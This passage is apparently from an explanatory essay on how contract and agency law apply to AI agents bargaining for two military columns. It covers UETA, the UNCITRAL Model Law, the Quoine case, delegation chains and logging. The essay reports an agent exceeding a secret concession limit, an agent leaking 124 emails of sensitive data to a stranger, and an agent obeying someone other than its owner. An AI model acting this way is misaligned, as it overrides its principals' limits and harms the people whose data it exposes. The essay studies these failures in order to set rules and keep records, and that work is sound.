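Legislation settles the simpler question of whether an automated agreement can be a valid contract. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is that state's version of one of the Act's main rules. It provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms, so a company cannot escape a contract just because it never saw it.

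The Act treats such an agent as a tool of the person who uses it. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, can cancel if the program gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. A program's own errors don't get this protection and fall under the ordinary law of mistake.

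The Model Law on Automated Contracting is more recent and expressly covers non-deterministic systems. The United Nations commission on trade law adopted it in 2024 and has published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide lists factors that help to identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. At the bridge, most of these factors suggest attributing each agent's actions to its own side.

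The guide treats attribution as a step that usually comes before deciding who is liable, and it leaves that decision to other law.

Article 8 deals with surprises, and countries can leave it out. It prevents one party from relying on an action by the other party's system if two conditions hold:

- The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The party that wants to rely on the action knew, or should have known, that the other did not expect it.

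The table applies the three tests to the trades on Quoine's exchange.

| Test | Whose view counts | Result for the trades |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore majority | The programmer or the person running the program, up to the time of the contract | Quoine could not cancel them |
| Mance's dissent | A reasonable trader who knows what happened | Quoine could cancel them |
| Article 8 | Both parties, judged partly by what was reasonable | Uncertain, because B2C2 recognised the problem only the next morning |

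Parties can also contract out of Article 8, and B2C2 would no doubt have argued that Quoine's "irreversible" clause did so. UNCITRAL encourages parties to settle such questions in advance, and its guide preserves the rules of trading platforms that reverse erroneous trades. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for companies, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

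### An agent that exceeds a secret limit

Suppose B's agent has a secret 10-minute limit and accepts the 15-minute detour anyway. Agency law distinguishes two kinds of authority that are relevant here. An agent has *actual authority* to do what it reasonably believes its principal has authorised. It has *apparent authority* to do what an outsider reasonably believes it may do, if that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

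The agent has no actual authority to accept a 15-minute detour. But if B's headquarters had told A that the agent "settles crossings for the engineers", A could reasonably believe that it did. If the agent were human, the agreement would then bind B despite the limit. The agent's own claim of authority would not be enough, because A's belief has to come from B's conduct. B could also adopt the agreement afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If B's commander learned at 10:05 that the agent had exceeded its limit and still took the carrier at noon, B could hardly reject the rest of the deal.

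Keeping the limit secret therefore weakens B's legal position. If A had known the limit, it could not reasonably have believed that the agent was free to exceed it, and B could have refused to honour the deal. But publishing the limit would invite A to demand all ten minutes. B could compromise by publishing a cap somewhat above the real limit and having ordinary code block anything over the cap.

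These rules developed for human agents, but treating the program as a tool leads to much the same result. Under the Model Law, the program's action is attributed to B even if B did not expect it, and B can rely on Article 8 only if A should have noticed that the action was unexpected. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention a real case in which Air Canada was liable after its customer-service software promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer.

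In the Singapore trades, Quoine's software had sold about 3,000 bitcoin for a customer who owned only about 13.5. Mance also questioned whether Quoine could have had even apparent authority to sell what the customer did not have, but nobody had argued the point.

### Does agency law fit?

Legal scholars disagree about how far to apply agency law to AI agents. Desai and Riedl use it to identify harms that designers should prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority or serving someone else's interests, but they do not want courts to treat software like an employee. Software engineers can prevent some of these harms more reliably than the threat of punishment can. An agent usually acts through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that another program will accept. Like a KAoS guard, an API can block a concession that exceeds the agent's limit. Desai and Riedl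 find that computer science has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to address both when training agents.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that current systems can meet these duties. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who built the agent and the user. The law also relies on agents having something to lose, but software has no money, reputation or freedom. Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which an agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after a stranger described the request as urgent. In another case, an agent obeyed someone other than its owner without consulting the owner first, although it had recognised that it should.

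The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since neither proposes simply applying the rules for human agents to software. They differ mainly on how much engineering can achieve. An API can enforce part of the duty of obedience, such as a ten-minute limit, but it cannot check whether the agent got good terms for B or told B's commander everything that mattered. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on loyalty and disclosure.

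The sceptics' objections matter less to A. An earlier version of their paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, points out that agency law exists largely to protect outsiders, and that principals bear the consequences of authorised acts they disagree with. A disloyal agent is a problem between B and whoever supplied it, and gives B no obvious reason to break a promise to A.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, focuses on developers, who continue to influence what an agent does while it appears to act only for its user. Lee argues that existing agency law cannot deal with this adequately. Suppose a manufacturer's overnight update makes B's agent more willing to concede. B's commander has changed nothing, and A cannot tell that anything has changed. If A's agent comes from the same manufacturer, one company influences both sides of the bargain. A human agent who served two principals would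 need the informed consent of both. Lee proposes adapting agency law to these hidden principals rather than abandoning it.

The problem grows when agents pass work to other agents. A 2026 post by Srinivasan for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal describes systems in which one company's agent chooses other companies' agents while it works, so no person has selected the combination. B's agent might ask a second company's agent for the length of the detour, and that agent might get its road data from a third. If the detour takes 40 minutes instead of 15, any of the three could be at fault. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents those who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't settle how to divide liability among several companies. One of her suggestions is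 to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise.

That presumption would give C's wounded someone to bring a claim against, but it could be unfair to a developer whose agent passed on a false figure in good faith. To rebut the presumption, the developer would need evidence of what each agent received and sent.

### Records that let a court reconstruct a bargain

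*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains why a list of completed tasks would not be enough. It defines delegation as a series of decisions that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits. In a long chain, each agent may carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, without checking whether the request still serves its original purpose. "Get the engineers there before C needs them" could become "find a route" at the first handover and "find the cheapest route" at the second. An investigator can find where the purpose was lost only if each handover includes the limits and the reason for the task.

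Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter controls on authority for irreversible actions. At the bridge, an agent might be allowed to ask another agent for a route but need fresh authority from its own side before giving up the crossing.

The legal questions in this section suggest what each side should keep.

| Question | Record that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Whose agent made the promise? | A verified identity for the agent, its principal and its developer |
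| What was it allowed to accept? | The mandate in force at that moment, and who changed it, when and why |
| What could the other side reasonably believe? | What each headquarters told the other about its agent, and every message between the agents |
| Did anyone know of a mistake beforehand? | Alerts, and the times when people opened them |
| Where did a wrong figure come from? | The instructions, data and results at every handover |

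The history of a setting can be decisive. The trial judge in the Singapore case heard that Boonen had lowered his fallback price twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The judge accepted that Boonen had legitimate reasons, which helped to show that he had not set a trap. If B's commander raises a limit from 10 minutes to 20, a record of the reason could matter just as much.

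Investigators can rerun a deterministic program on the same data and get the same price. A language model may produce a different result, so the log has to contain its actual messages, its instructions, the model version and any information it looked up. The model's own explanation of why it accepted an offer is weaker evidence, because it may not match what produced the decision.

Srinivasan would require logs at every handover between agents. UNCITRAL considered a general duty to disclose information but left the matter to other laws, and it warns in its guide that an outside supplier's information may be protected from disclosure. A force that buys an agent should therefore make access to its logs a term of the purchase contract. Partners could also have both agents sign the same record of the final terms, so that neither side can later produce a different version.

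### Why none of this binds two columns of one army

If the medical column and the engineers belong to the same force, they cannot sue each other, because in law both are parts of one state, which cannot make a contract with itself. Their commanders do not own the vehicles or the right to cross, and a common superior can cancel the agreement at any time without compensating either column. If B's commander breaks a promise to lend a vehicle or give way, the consequences come from orders and military discipline.

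Columns from different countries represent separate legal persons, and their governments could agree to make their agents' bargains binding. But a column commander seldom has authority to commit a government, and civil courts are usually reluctant to judge what foreign forces do in the field. Even if contract law applied, C would gain little, because a contract normally gives rights only to those who made it.

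A headquarters can still issue these rules as orders. It could require each column to honour what its agent agrees, forbid either column from holding the other to an obvious error, and require both to keep the records listed above. It would also have to name an officer who can settle disputes within minutes, whereas the Singapore courts took almost three years to decide whether Quoine could cancel one night's trades.
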